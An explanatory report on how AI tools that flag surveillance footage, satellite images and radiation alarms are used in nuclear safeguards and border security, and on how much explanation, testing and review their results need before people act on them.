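# Explaining AI results in nuclear safeguards and nuclear security decisions

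## Where AI enters safeguards and nuclear security decisions

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, runs its own checks inside the European Union. Nuclear security is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage or smuggling involving nuclear or other radioactive material, and is done by each State's police, customs officers, regulators and site guards. People in both fields have begun to use machine-learning models, which are programs that derive their rules from examples rather than from a programmer. A model might flag a stretch of surveillance footage, part of a satellite image or an odd radiation reading. A flag means that a person should look at the item, and is not a finding about anyone.

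States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. Many also accept an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places so that it can look for undeclared nuclear material and activities. In June 2025, 191 States had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an additional protocol, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

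### From one observation to a conclusion about a State

Suppose a camera above a spent-fuel pool, the tank where a reactor's used fuel cools, records a transport cask leaving the hall one night. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so the camera is there to detect events such as undeclared cask movements.

IAEA staff decide well in advance what to monitor in a State. Every State has a State evaluation group, a team from the Department of Safeguards with the expertise to evaluate everything the IAEA knows about the State. The group works out the paths by which the State could acquire material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. It then chooses the checks, which are more frequent and intensive for short paths (two years or less is "near term") and for paths through sensitive material such as unirradiated plutonium. According to the IAEA, several levels of managers and a committee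 review the plan before the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it. The IAEA also settles practical arrangements with the State's safeguards authority in advance.

The pictures go to an inspector, who decides whether the cask matters. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*, a paper on a project with two US national laboratories, reports that at some facilities an inspector needs several person-days on average to review one month of video. If the cask does matter, the inspector asks only whether the operator's declaration accounts for it. Casks move for routine reasons, including maintenance and training, and a form can arrive late.

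If the declaration has no entry for that night, the IAEA follows up. An inspector may ask the operator about it on the next visit, check the cask's seal, or measure what is inside. In a harder case, the IAEA writes to the State's authority. The IAEA chooses what to request, but the State decides how to respond and may not honour its obligations. The exchanges with Iran in 2026 are an extreme example. In a report to its Board of Governors, the IAEA (2026) recounts that Iran replied on 2 February that conditions after attacks on the country made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the Agency wrote again, requesting a visit it had called off in June 2025 to examine and verify the design of an Iranian plant.

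The answer then goes to the State evaluation group, which checks whether it is consistent with everything else the group has, including the State's declarations, inspectors' measurements, laboratory results from swipe samples, commercial satellite images and trade data. An unexplained cask matters little if a fresh count of the pool matches the accounting records, but much more if the count falls short.

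Once a year the IAEA's Secretariat, the staff under the Director General, draws a safeguards conclusion for each State where it can. People draw this formal finding about the State's nuclear material from all the evidence, and models have no part in that last step. Participants in an IAEA workshop on AI, summarised in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), held that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions. The conclusions appear in the annual Safeguards Statement, which goes to the IAEA's Board as part of the Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board, made up of 35 governments, does not repeat the evaluation. Its members comment on the report, and some press for its publication, as Australia did in June 2026 in *Agenda item 5(c)* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026).

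When nobody can resolve a problem, the IAEA's Director General reports it to the Board, which decides what to do. The Board can go as far as finding a state in non-compliance and referring the case to the UN Security Council. In one such report, the Director General told the Board that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, and that the Agency could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. In a resolution that the IAEA (2026) circulated, the Board repeated its call on Iran to remedy its non-compliance and asked the Director General to report again at its next regular session.

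By that point the observation has passed from an inspector to an evaluation group, managers, the Director General and diplomats. If a model first flagged it, probably none of these people built the model, and fewer of them have looked at the image at each later stage. Each has to be able to tell the next why the flag deserved a second look and what people then established without the model.

### How much there is to check

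Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA ran almost 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked over 24,000 seals. It also carried out close to 3,000 field verifications, took just under 1,000 samples and obtained over 2,800 commercial satellite images. The cameras create most of the tedious work. If each took one picture every ten minutes (real intervals vary by site), they would produce more than 73 million pictures a year, almost all showing no activity.

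The process ends in a small set of graded conclusions about States. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* summarises the published Statement for 2025. According to that summary, the IAEA applied safeguards at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 States (191 in the symposium video) and drew conclusions for 179 of those States. For 75 States it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Specialists call this the broader conclusion, because it also covers material that a State might have hidden. For another 63 States with an additional protocol, the evaluation was unfinished, and the IAEA's conclusion covered only declared material. It gave the same limited assurance for 32 States without a protocol in force. It drew no conclusion for 11 States, because an outdated arrangement for countries with little nuclear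 material keeps it from verifying enough.

The result for an individual State can also fall between the standard categories. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that the IAEA drew a conclusion for Ukraine but could not draw the broader one, because the war prevents it from verifying some declared material. It also records that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. A government reading such findings will want to know what they are based on, whether or not software helped sort the evidence.

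### A decision taken in minutes

Radiation alarms at borders work on a different timescale. A lorry drives between two pillars holding detectors that count gamma rays, and often neutrons, and the system compares the count with the natural background. A simple rule sounds the alarm when the count exceeds B + k√B, where B is the average count from background alone, √B is the typical size of the random variation around it, and k is a number the authority chooses. If B is 400 and k is 4, the alarm sounds above 480 counts.

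When a lorry sets off a radiation alarm, an officer reads the cargo papers while other vehicles queue behind it, then sends the lorry aside and measures it again with a handheld instrument designed to identify the isotope. Most of these alarms have an innocent cause. Fertiliser contains potassium-40, ceramics and some minerals contain thorium or uranium, and a passenger who has just had a hospital scan can also set off the detectors. The officer lets the lorry go if the isotope, the papers and the driver's account are consistent. Otherwise, the officer holds it and calls a specialist, who may be looking at the data from another city.

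The officer decides alone, or nearly alone, under national law and in front of the person affected, with no evaluation group to weigh the alarm against a year of other evidence. A wrong alarm can delay that person for an hour or lead to an arrest, and a wrong release may let smuggled material through for good. A model that sorts alarms into "probably cargo" and "look again" would therefore be much closer to the final decision than one that marks images for an inspector in Vienna, even if both did the same kind of calculation.

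### What AI does now, and what is still research

AI use has gone furthest in the review of surveillance video. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised the use of deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, to analyse surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada, and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that this has substantially reduced the time inspectors spend on review. Those seven facilities are a small fraction of the places under safeguards, though many of those places have no cameras. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* reports that the centre's own tool cut manual review by 98%.

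Newer work tests models that handle both images and text, which could let an inspector search footage by typing a description. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026), in *FatCat*, took a set of such tools to a training exercise, ran object detection on the images overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. The audience liked the text search, which is a reason to keep working on it but little evidence of how often it finds the right image.

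Published work on satellite images looks more like research. Lee and Song (2025) trained a neural network to detect buildings and other artificial structures, partly on pictures of well-known nuclear complexes, and then tested it on images of nuclear facilities from several sources. Detecting structures is a useful first step towards noticing new ones, but an analyst still has to determine what they are for. The IAEA buys and studies many satellite images, and the same 2025 workshop that ruled out letting machines draw conclusions was still advising the agency to build its own benchmarks for models that analyse these images.

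The IAEA already uses automation every day to handle text, mostly for sorting. Software collects news, scientific papers and other open sources, and an analyst validates each item before it is treated as relevant to safeguards. The IAEA reports progress in using machine learning to make this collection and processing more efficient. It has also introduced document-processing software that helps to enter paper declarations into its databases. Its chatbot, a large language model that runs offline on the Agency's own computers, supports administrative work. Mistakes by any of these tools can matter, for example when an evaluation starts from a mistyped declaration, but none of the tools produces an accusation against a State.

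Analysts have used statistics to interpret radiation and process measurements for decades. At plants that handle material in bulk, as powder or liquid, evaluators compare the operator's accounts with independent measurements and check whether the difference is larger than measurement error would explain. The portal rule at the border is a similar statistical method. Researchers have also trained neural networks to identify the isotope behind a gamma-ray spectrum and to detect unusual patterns in data from a running plant. Most of this work is best regarded as research and trials, because good results on recorded data are not enough to justify relying on a network to decide whether to stop a lorry or question a State.

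The IAEA plans to expand its use of AI, partly with outside funding. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces "SGAi", an initiative to find uses for AI and deploy it under written policies, and "SGLake", which will bring the Department's scattered data onto one platform. Its list of the 17 capabilities most in need of outside support includes analytical tools that use AI and staff literacy in information technology, AI included. The need for staff literacy suggests that many of the people who will receive the flags are not yet comfortable with them. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* (2026) for the symposium lists the deployment of AI and the oversight of AI tools during their working life as separate topics.

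### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most of the tools that raise flags are classifiers, which assign an input to a category, such as "cask" or "no cask". The model usually computes a score, often between 0 and 1, and the software raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold that people have set. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability of a cask only if somebody has checked that nine in ten images with that score show one.

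A classifier can flag something irrelevant, such as a crane hook that looks like a cask from above (a false positive), or fail to flag something relevant (a false negative). The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 images, 20 of which show a cask.

| Threshold | Cask, flagged | Cask, missed (false negative) | No cask, flagged (false positive) | No cask, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 180 | 9,800 |
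| 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 9,950 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 150 false alarms but misses three real casks that the lower threshold would have flagged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious it is to miss a cask and how many flags an inspector can review carefully, so a person has to choose the threshold and should be able to explain the choice. Even at 0.8, two in three flags are false alarms because casks are so rare in the footage.

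At the lower threshold, the inspector opens 198 images instead of 10,000, or 98% fewer, but never sees two of the 20 images that show a cask. A figure for time saved is therefore incomplete without a figure for events missed. It also matters whether people count images or events. Missing the two images has no effect if all 20 show the same cask crossing the hall, but if those two are the only pictures of a second cask, the model has missed an event the camera was there to record.

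The inspector in this example is a reviewer, meaning a person without AI training who must accept, reject or act on a flagged result. Reviewers can fall into over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. An inspector over-relies on the software by clearing a month of footage because it marked nothing, when a quick look would have revealed the cask.

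### Interpretable models, explanations and transparency

"Explainable AI" can mean several things. One is an interpretable model, whose rule a person can read and follow. The portal rule is an example, since anyone can check that 495 is more than 480. Another is a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as whether the gamma count is high, whether there are neutrons, and whether the papers list fertiliser. A person can explain a result from such a model by reading out the rule.

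A deep neural network is a black-box model because its rule consists of millions of numbers that a person could not understand by reading them. For these models, engineers use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. A common kind is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the score. On a surveillance image, it often takes the form of a coloured overlay that is brightest over the regions that raised the score most. The overlay may misrepresent how the model reached its output. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model actually does, and an explanation with very low fidelity can still be persuasive. High fidelity does not make the model's flag correct either, since a faithful overlay may show that the model mistook a shadow for a cask.

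Transparency means disclosing how people built, tested and use the system as a whole. For the cask model, that would cover which facilities the training images came from, how many casks it missed in tests, who authorised it and what inspectors do with its flags. An organisation can disclose all of this and still be unable to explain why one image scored 0.83. It can also give a reviewer an overlay for that image without disclosing the test results. In June 2026, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna thanked the IAEA for information on how the Department of Safeguards uses AI, which is transparency in this sense. A State that wants to know why inspectors are asking about a particular night at a particular pool needs an explanation of the specific result that prompted the question.

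## Deciding how much explanation a decision requires

At least four people on the inspecting side may have to explain the flag before a State hears anything about the cask, and they do not all need the same explanation.

An inspector can usually check whether an image has been correctly flagged as showing a cask by looking at it. An overlay may help the inspector find the cask in a cluttered hall, but the neighbouring frames and the operator's declaration confirm whether the flag is right. Explanations matter far more when the inspector can't check the result by eye. If a neural network reports an unusual pattern across hundreds of process measurements at a plant, the inspector can do little with the alert until someone can identify which measurements changed, when, and by how much compared with a normal week.

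A single overlay is almost no help to a supervisor judging whether the inspector's tool is sound. The supervisor needs test results from similar facilities, a list of the conditions in which the model does badly (such as steam over the pool), and some idea of how inspectors behave when using it. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, warns that a person who accepts every recommendation no longer works as a backstop. Even at the stricter threshold in the earlier cask example, two of every three flags were false alarms. If inspectors using such a tool had not rejected a flag for months, their supervisor should suspect that they had stopped checking the flags.

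The manager who decides whether to write to the State's authority must judge whether the result is good enough to act on. That depends on what staff have established without the model, how wrong the remaining evidence could be, and how much harm a mistake would do. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues, 2024) separates this manager's needs from the developer's. The paper comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that does national security work. It treats credibility as the technical basis of a model, which is the developer's responsibility, and trust as the decision-maker's state of mind. Goode and colleagues want credibility to lead to trust, but a manager can also trust a model with a weak technical basis because somebody presented it well.

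An auditor may ask a year later whether anyone can reproduce the result. Reproducing it requires the original image, the exact version of the model, the threshold in force that night and a record of who did what. The IAEA's nuclear power report advises plants to tell their regulator whether a model is locked or keeps training on new data, and the difference matters here too. A model that retrains every month might score the same image 0.83 in March and 0.61 in June, and without the March version nobody could show why an inspector opened it.

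An explanation of a single result therefore helps the inspector most. An organisation that only buys an overlay tool does little for the other three.

### What nuclear organisations ask for

Official advice on explaining AI in the nuclear field is recent, and most of it concerns reactors. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC), is mainly about the safety and security of nuclear facilities. The IAEA's 2025 report is for companies that run power plants. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has run an exercise called RegLab, in which regulators, operators and technologists examined a hypothetical AI tool that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. Only the IAEA workshop of January 2025, where 30 outside experts met the Agency's staff,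 was specifically about safeguards.

The reactor advice partly applies to safeguards. When a control system fails, operators may have no time to step in, while a mistaken safeguards flag goes to several people who can spend weeks checking it. But designers of safeguards monitors have to assume that the facility operator might be trying to fool the system, whereas reactor monitors are designed mostly with faults and accidents in mind.

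All these groups accept that a more serious decision needs more checking. The IAEA's power report calls for developers to provide a level of explainability "commensurate to the application" and adds that explainability usually takes priority over accuracy in safety-critical uses. The three regulators offer a grid that plots how serious a failure would be against how much the system does without people. They see more room for flexibility where a failure would matter little, but where it would matter a great deal, they ask whether somebody can verify the output before acting on it. Engineers can check the output of a tool that helps them design a safety system, but nobody can check a reactor-protection algorithm's output in the time available, so either the algorithm has to work or a sturdier system has to catch its failures.

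According to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants found explainable AI essential for a safety justification but not enough by itself where the safety stakes are high. They wanted systems to "show their working" with quantified justifications that an auditor could check. They also wanted defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers, so that one failure does not decide the outcome. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives examples from the exercise, such as using a fixed rule or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output, or using the AI as a second analysis beside a conventional one. Participants also suggested tight limits to stop a tool from working in conditions outside its training.

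The RegLab findings are opinions about an imagined case. The OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 people attended the October 2025 workshop in Toronto. But the participants are the kinds of people who would have to approve or run such a tool, and others have drawn up similar lists. Speakers on a panel described in the OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* grouped explainability with validation and uncertainty measurement. In research for the UK regulator, Adelard treats limited explainability as one of several difficulties, along with the limits of verification and the way systems change over time.

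Neither an inspector nor a State could enforce any of this advice. The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. The IAEA describes the good practices in its power report as expert opinion without the consensus of all Member States, and the workshop summary has a disclaimer that the views are the participants' own. RegLab's participants recommended that working groups develop good-practice guidance. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators' view that agreed standards for AI in the nuclear field are unlikely in the near future. Slides by the OECD NEA (2025) list a later RegLab cycle, planned for 2026 or 2027, on using AI to develop safety, security, safeguards and environmental cases. That topic is closer to explaining a flag, but it is still a different task.

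The rules that matter most to IAEA inspectors would be those of their own department. The workshop's organisers expected its results to inform the Department's "internal policies and guidelines for AI", and the IAEA has promised written policies for its SGAi initiative. No such policies or guidelines appear to be public, so an outsider cannot tell what explanation, if any, the Department requires before inspectors rely on a model. Safeguards agreements require the Agency to "take full account of technological developments", which encourages new tools but sets no standard for explaining them.

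### Where general AI law applies

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI law that might apply, but it probably does not cover most of the uses described here. Its strictest requirements, which are being phased in, apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists largely by purpose. For most of the listed purposes, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The list includes assessing the security risk posed by a person entering the EU and evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation. It could therefore cover a model that rates drivers or one that police use to weigh evidence against a suspected smuggler, but probably not one that sorts the gamma-ray spectra of cargo. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which might exempt some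 of the tools that guards and intelligence services use.

The Act applies less clearly to safeguards. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, and the Act does cover EU institutions, but nothing on its high-risk list appears to cover the review of surveillance video at a fuel pool. The IAEA is based in Vienna, inside the EU, but it is an international organisation with legal immunities, which would make it very difficult for a government or company to enforce the Act against it.

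In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) required federal agencies to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The precautions include testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a route to appeal. A customs tool would probably count if it in effect decided whom to detain, but probably not if it only suggested which lorry to measure first. The memorandum excludes national security systems, and therefore much of the work at the laboratories that build detection tools. It also covers testing and oversight more than the explanation of individual results, although an appeal is hard if nobody can say what the tool contributed.

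So for most of these uses, the organisation decides for itself how much explanation to demand.

### Is an unexplained result usable?

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, have argued for requiring a good deal of explanation. In PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021), the scientist Tom Grimes describes a program that seemed to have learned to tell huskies from wolves but failed on a new batch of photographs. Most of the huskies in its training pictures had been indoors and most of the wolves outdoors, and it had learned to recognise the background. A safeguards model could make the same mistake by, for example, learning to associate casks with the hall's maintenance lights being on.

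The wolf program failed a test, but Grimes argues that testing is not enough because national security work often lacks the data for a good test. Suppose a model catches all 20 known events in a trial. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5% only when p reaches about 14%. A model that misses one event in eight would still get a perfect score about 7% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one in a hundred, the trial would need about 300 events without a miss, all of them resembling what a State might really do. Nobody has 300 recordings of a State diverting spent fuel. An explanation gives the team another way to catch the error, because an expert can notice that the model relies on the lights before the lights mislead it.

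Grimes's colleague Mark Greaves adds that being right 99 times out of 100 does not satisfy people who want to know which factors counted and how much. PNNL says that policy makers also demand to know the basis of AI results about nuclear explosions or the movement of dangerous materials. Marc Wonders, then a graduate fellow at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, made the strongest claim. In PNNL's *Graduate Fellow Explores Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2021), he held that AI for detecting proliferation must "in many cases" be explainable to be usable, which leaves room for exceptions.

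The IAEA's workshop participants accepted that AI's decisions may not always be fully explainable and called it crucial that systems and their outputs "remain rigorously validated". There is a good argument that validation is sometimes enough, though the participants did not claim that it always is. An inspector who opens a flagged image and sees a cask has validated that output, and why the network flagged it no longer matters much. An organisation that refused every result it could not fully explain would have to give up tools that save weeks of review and whose individual flags anyone can check in seconds. The three regulators go further and consider it "not currently feasible" to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. If they are right, requiring full explanation would currently rule out using AI at all.

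Validation also covers missed detections, which explanations mostly do not. Reviewers read explanations for the images that the model flags, but not for the thousands it passes over, so an overlay will not reveal a missed cask. To find out how often the model misses casks, somebody has to test it on footage where the cask locations are already known.

The same three regulators, however, argue that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to provide significant assurance of their safety. They would limit what the AI can do and put simpler, independent systems around it. They are concerned with reactors, but the problem may be worse in safeguards, where a State that understood the model could arrange events to look unlike anything in the test set.

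Which side is right depends largely on whether a person can check the flagged item without the model's help. A person can do this with most surveillance images, so good test results and a human check are enough to justify asking the next question, and an explanation is helpful but not necessary. PNNL's argument is stronger when a person can't check the item independently, as with an odd pattern in process data. An unexplained alert might then justify looking for other evidence, but it is too weak to put to a State.

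### Sandia's four levels

Goode and colleagues turn this kind of judgement into a table, adapted from a 2007 scheme for judging how far to rely on computer simulations in high-consequence work. The level of explanation required depends on how serious the decision's consequences are and how far the decision relies on the model alone. The wording below condenses theirs.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
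|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's influence on the decision | Minimal | Some | High | Makes the decision |
| Consequence | Low | Moderate | High | High |
| Why use a black-box model? | No answer needed | Partial answer | Full answer | Rigorous answer |
| Explanations | None | Some, of single results or of the whole model | Both kinds, and assessed | Both kinds, comprehensive and assessed |
| Review | Own judgement | Informal, inside the institution | Formal and independent, inside the institution | Independent, from outside the institution |
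| Assumption that the model uses sensible relationships | Taken for granted | Many strong assumptions | Some assumptions | No significant assumptions |

Under the row on black-box models, a team may use one if it explains why the more complex model is better than a simpler one. The explanation must be more rigorous when the stakes are higher. A team that has never tried a short decision tree on the same data would struggle to give that explanation.

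In the row on explanations, the Sandia team distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single result, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves in general. For the cask model, a local explanation might be the overlay on one image, and a global one might be a finding that the model relies mostly on the cask's outline and hardly at all on the lighting. From Level 2 upwards, a team has to assess its explanations as well as produce them, because explanations only approximate the model. Goode and colleagues observe that the field currently puts little emphasis on such assessment, so many teams will find this the hardest requirement to meet.

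In the review row, the reviewers are more independent of the people who built the model at each level. At Level 1, a colleague can review the model informally. Level 2 requires a formal review by people outside the team, and Level 3 requires one by people outside the institution, who have less reason to want the project to succeed.

The last row covers how much the team assumes without checking. At Level 0, the team assumes that the model has learned scientifically reasonable relationships, and at Level 3 it should have hardly any such assumptions left. This row depends on the one about explanations, because an unfaithful overlay could lead a team to wrongly believe it had ruled out the wolf-and-husky mistake.

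The scheme is a proposal, which the slides present as work in progress. The team designed it for scientific machine learning, in which models replace or correct physics simulations, and asks whether it would suit other kinds of machine learning. It leaves out how often the model is wrong because it is meant to be one part of a larger table on a model's credibility, so anyone who uses it for safeguards should add test results. In the scheme's own table, influence and consequence rise together. In nuclear work they often don't, and the three examples below show what happens then.

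### A video filter, a border alarm and a case against a State

Judged by the images it flags, a filter that sorts surveillance video looks like Level 0 or 1, because an inspector checks those images and a false alarm takes only a few seconds to dismiss. But the filter's influence over the images it does not flag is close to total, because in effect nobody will look at them. The consequence of missing an event depends on what else protects the same material. If the casks have seals, inspectors count the fuel and somebody looks through a random sample of the unflagged images, one missed event is unlikely to hide a diversion, and Level 1 seems reasonable. The team would then need to explain in part why a neural network works better than a simple motion detector (which cranes and flickering lamps would set off), provide some sample overlays and have colleagues review the filter informally. If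 the footage is the main evidence about unirradiated plutonium, Level 2 is safer, and a formal review should concentrate on missed events.

At the border, how much explanation is required depends on what the officer does with the result. The B + k√B rule is an interpretable model, so it does not need to be defended as a black box. A model that labels alarms "probably cargo" or "look again" is at Level 1 as long as the officer measures every lorry a second time, whatever the label. If the service lets "probably cargo" lorries drive on without that measurement, the same software is at Level 3, because the model is now making the decision and a mistake could let smuggled plutonium into the country. It would also move to the corner of the regulators' grid where failure is serious and nobody can verify the output in time.

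The officer has only minutes to decide and a queue waiting, so most of the explaining has to happen beforehand, in testing, outside review and training. The explanation the officer sees can be a single line, for instance that the spectrum has a peak at 1,461 keV, which matches potassium-40 and is easy to check against cargo papers that list fertiliser. The service can also add a fixed rule of the sort that RegLab's participants favoured, such as one that no lorry with a raised neutron count goes through on the model's score alone. Such a rule is easy to defend to a minister or a court, and it still applies when the model is wrong for reasons that nobody understands.

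A flag that contributes to a case against a State has the highest consequence in this field. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Nuclear Peace*, an academic paper about a possible AI policy for the IAEA, notes that neighbours, adversaries and world leaders all take signals from the Agency's conclusions. But the model's influence is usually small by then. If the flag prompted a visit and inspectors counted the fuel and found some missing, the case depends on their count. The table has no column for high consequence and minimal influence. Level 2 is a sensible choice because the State will probably challenge the first step as well as the last, and a formal internal review prepares the Agency for that.

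When the flag is itself the evidence, the decision calls for Level 3, including reviewers from outside the Agency. For example, the material may be gone and the building demolished, and the only sign of what happened may be a pattern that a network found in old data and that no analyst can confirm by eye. Outside reviewers would be hard to find because the data include confidential information about the State, and the State could object to experts from a rival's national laboratory, where much of the expertise is. If the IAEA cannot arrange such a review, it should treat the flag as a lead and build the case on what people can establish independently. The workshop participants' view that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions supports this approach.

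A flag can also move up the scale later. The filter that marked the cask may have gone through a Level 1 review as a convenience for inspectors, and two years later its output may be in a file that goes to the Board. The team cannot then recover a model version it deleted or a threshold nobody wrote down. The IAEA's power report notes that operators may have to keep some data indefinitely to explain later failures. For a safeguards filter, keeping the image, the model, the threshold and the inspector's notes takes little effort at the time, and it is worth doing even for tools that seem too minor to need it.

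## Weighing accuracy against interpretability when choosing a model

From Level 1 upwards, Sandia's scheme requires a team to say why it chose a black-box model, and the team will usually answer that the black box is more accurate. Data from Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory that works on reactors, suggest that this is only sometimes true, and that choosing a readable model does not always mean missing more events. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at the same laboratory, nevertheless describes an "inherent trade-off" in which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate.

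### The circulating-water case

Idaho National Laboratory worked with PSEG Nuclear, which runs the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Pumps there draw river water to cool the plant's condensers, and grass and debris clog the chambers (waterboxes) that the water passes through. The researchers trained models to tell a fouled waterbox from a healthy one using hourly readings, such as the motor current and the rise in water temperature. Although this is a maintenance problem, the readings resemble the process data that a safeguards analyst might get from a plant.

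*Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports results for three kinds of black-box model. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, was right 89.3% of the time on a pump left out of training. In a separate test on time periods left out of training, the best random forest (many trees that vote) averaged 85.5% and the best deep neural network 83.0%. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either model's results, about four points. The team didn't test a simple model, so these figures can't show how much accuracy would be lost by choosing an interpretable one.

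The 2023 report filled that gap by testing six types of model. Walker and colleagues trained each type on five pairs of pumps and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until every pair had been the test pair. They measured recall, the share of real fouling records that a model finds. They also varied the number of healthy records per fouled record. The table gives the median recall for five of the six types.

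| Healthy records per fouled one | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Gaussian Bayes (a simple probability model) | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With equal numbers of healthy and fouled records, the decision tree did as well as the neural network, and making the network bigger did not significantly improve its results. With five healthy records per fouled one, the typical tree classified every record as healthy, while the network still detected 82% of the fouling. Walker and colleagues conclude that simple and complex models perform comparably on balanced, well-prepared data and that complex ones may do better otherwise, which is a much narrower claim than that accuracy and interpretability inherently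 trade off.

The tree's collapse matters for safeguards, where the events of interest are far rarer than one record in six. But the cause may be the threshold for raising a flag. A decision tree normally labels each end point according to the majority of training records there. If 40% of the records at an end point show fouling, that is more than twice the overall rate, yet the tree raises no flag because most of the records are healthy. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% would flag them but also produce more false alarms. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that flags every record scores a perfect 1.00. The last row therefore shows that the trees failed as Idaho set them up, which is weaker evidence that a readable model had to fail.

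### Rudin's objection and the Rashomon set

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the idea that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, which she calls a "myth" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns each record something meaningful, such as a temperature, a neutron count or a date. She argues that short rule lists and simple weighted sums often do about as well as deep networks on such data when it is well prepared.

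Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy data, including repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The bigger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, then reprocessing the data and trying again. Most benchmarks miss this benefit because they run every algorithm once on a frozen dataset. A safeguards team could benefit similarly if it read a decision tree, saw that the first split was on the hall's maintenance lights, and removed them from the inputs.

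Rudin also argues that people often have to combine a model's score with information the model never had, and that a black box makes this hard. For example, a border officer with a lorry's cargo papers needs to know whether the model has already used them. If the papers list fertiliser and the model has already taken that into account, an officer who lowers the suspicion again counts the same evidence twice.

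But why should an accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer is the Rashomon set, named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. The set contains every model whose error is within some small margin ε of the best model's error:

error(model) ≤ error(best) + ε

A limited amount of data can't single out one best model, so the set of models that perform about equally well may be very large. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simple rule could approximate well, and that rule may belong to the set too. She suspects this happens often, because very different algorithms frequently get similar scores on the same data. In Idaho's balanced test, for example, a network, a boosted model and a single tree scored within 0.01 of each other.

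By this argument, a good simple model is likely to exist but not guaranteed, and Rudin accepts that finding it can be computationally hard. The Rashomon set also makes flags harder to justify. Two models with equal overall accuracy can disagree about a particular night at a particular pool, and a State could fairly ask why the inspectors used the one that flagged it. To answer, the team needs a reason for its choice of model that it wrote down before the flag was raised.

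### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

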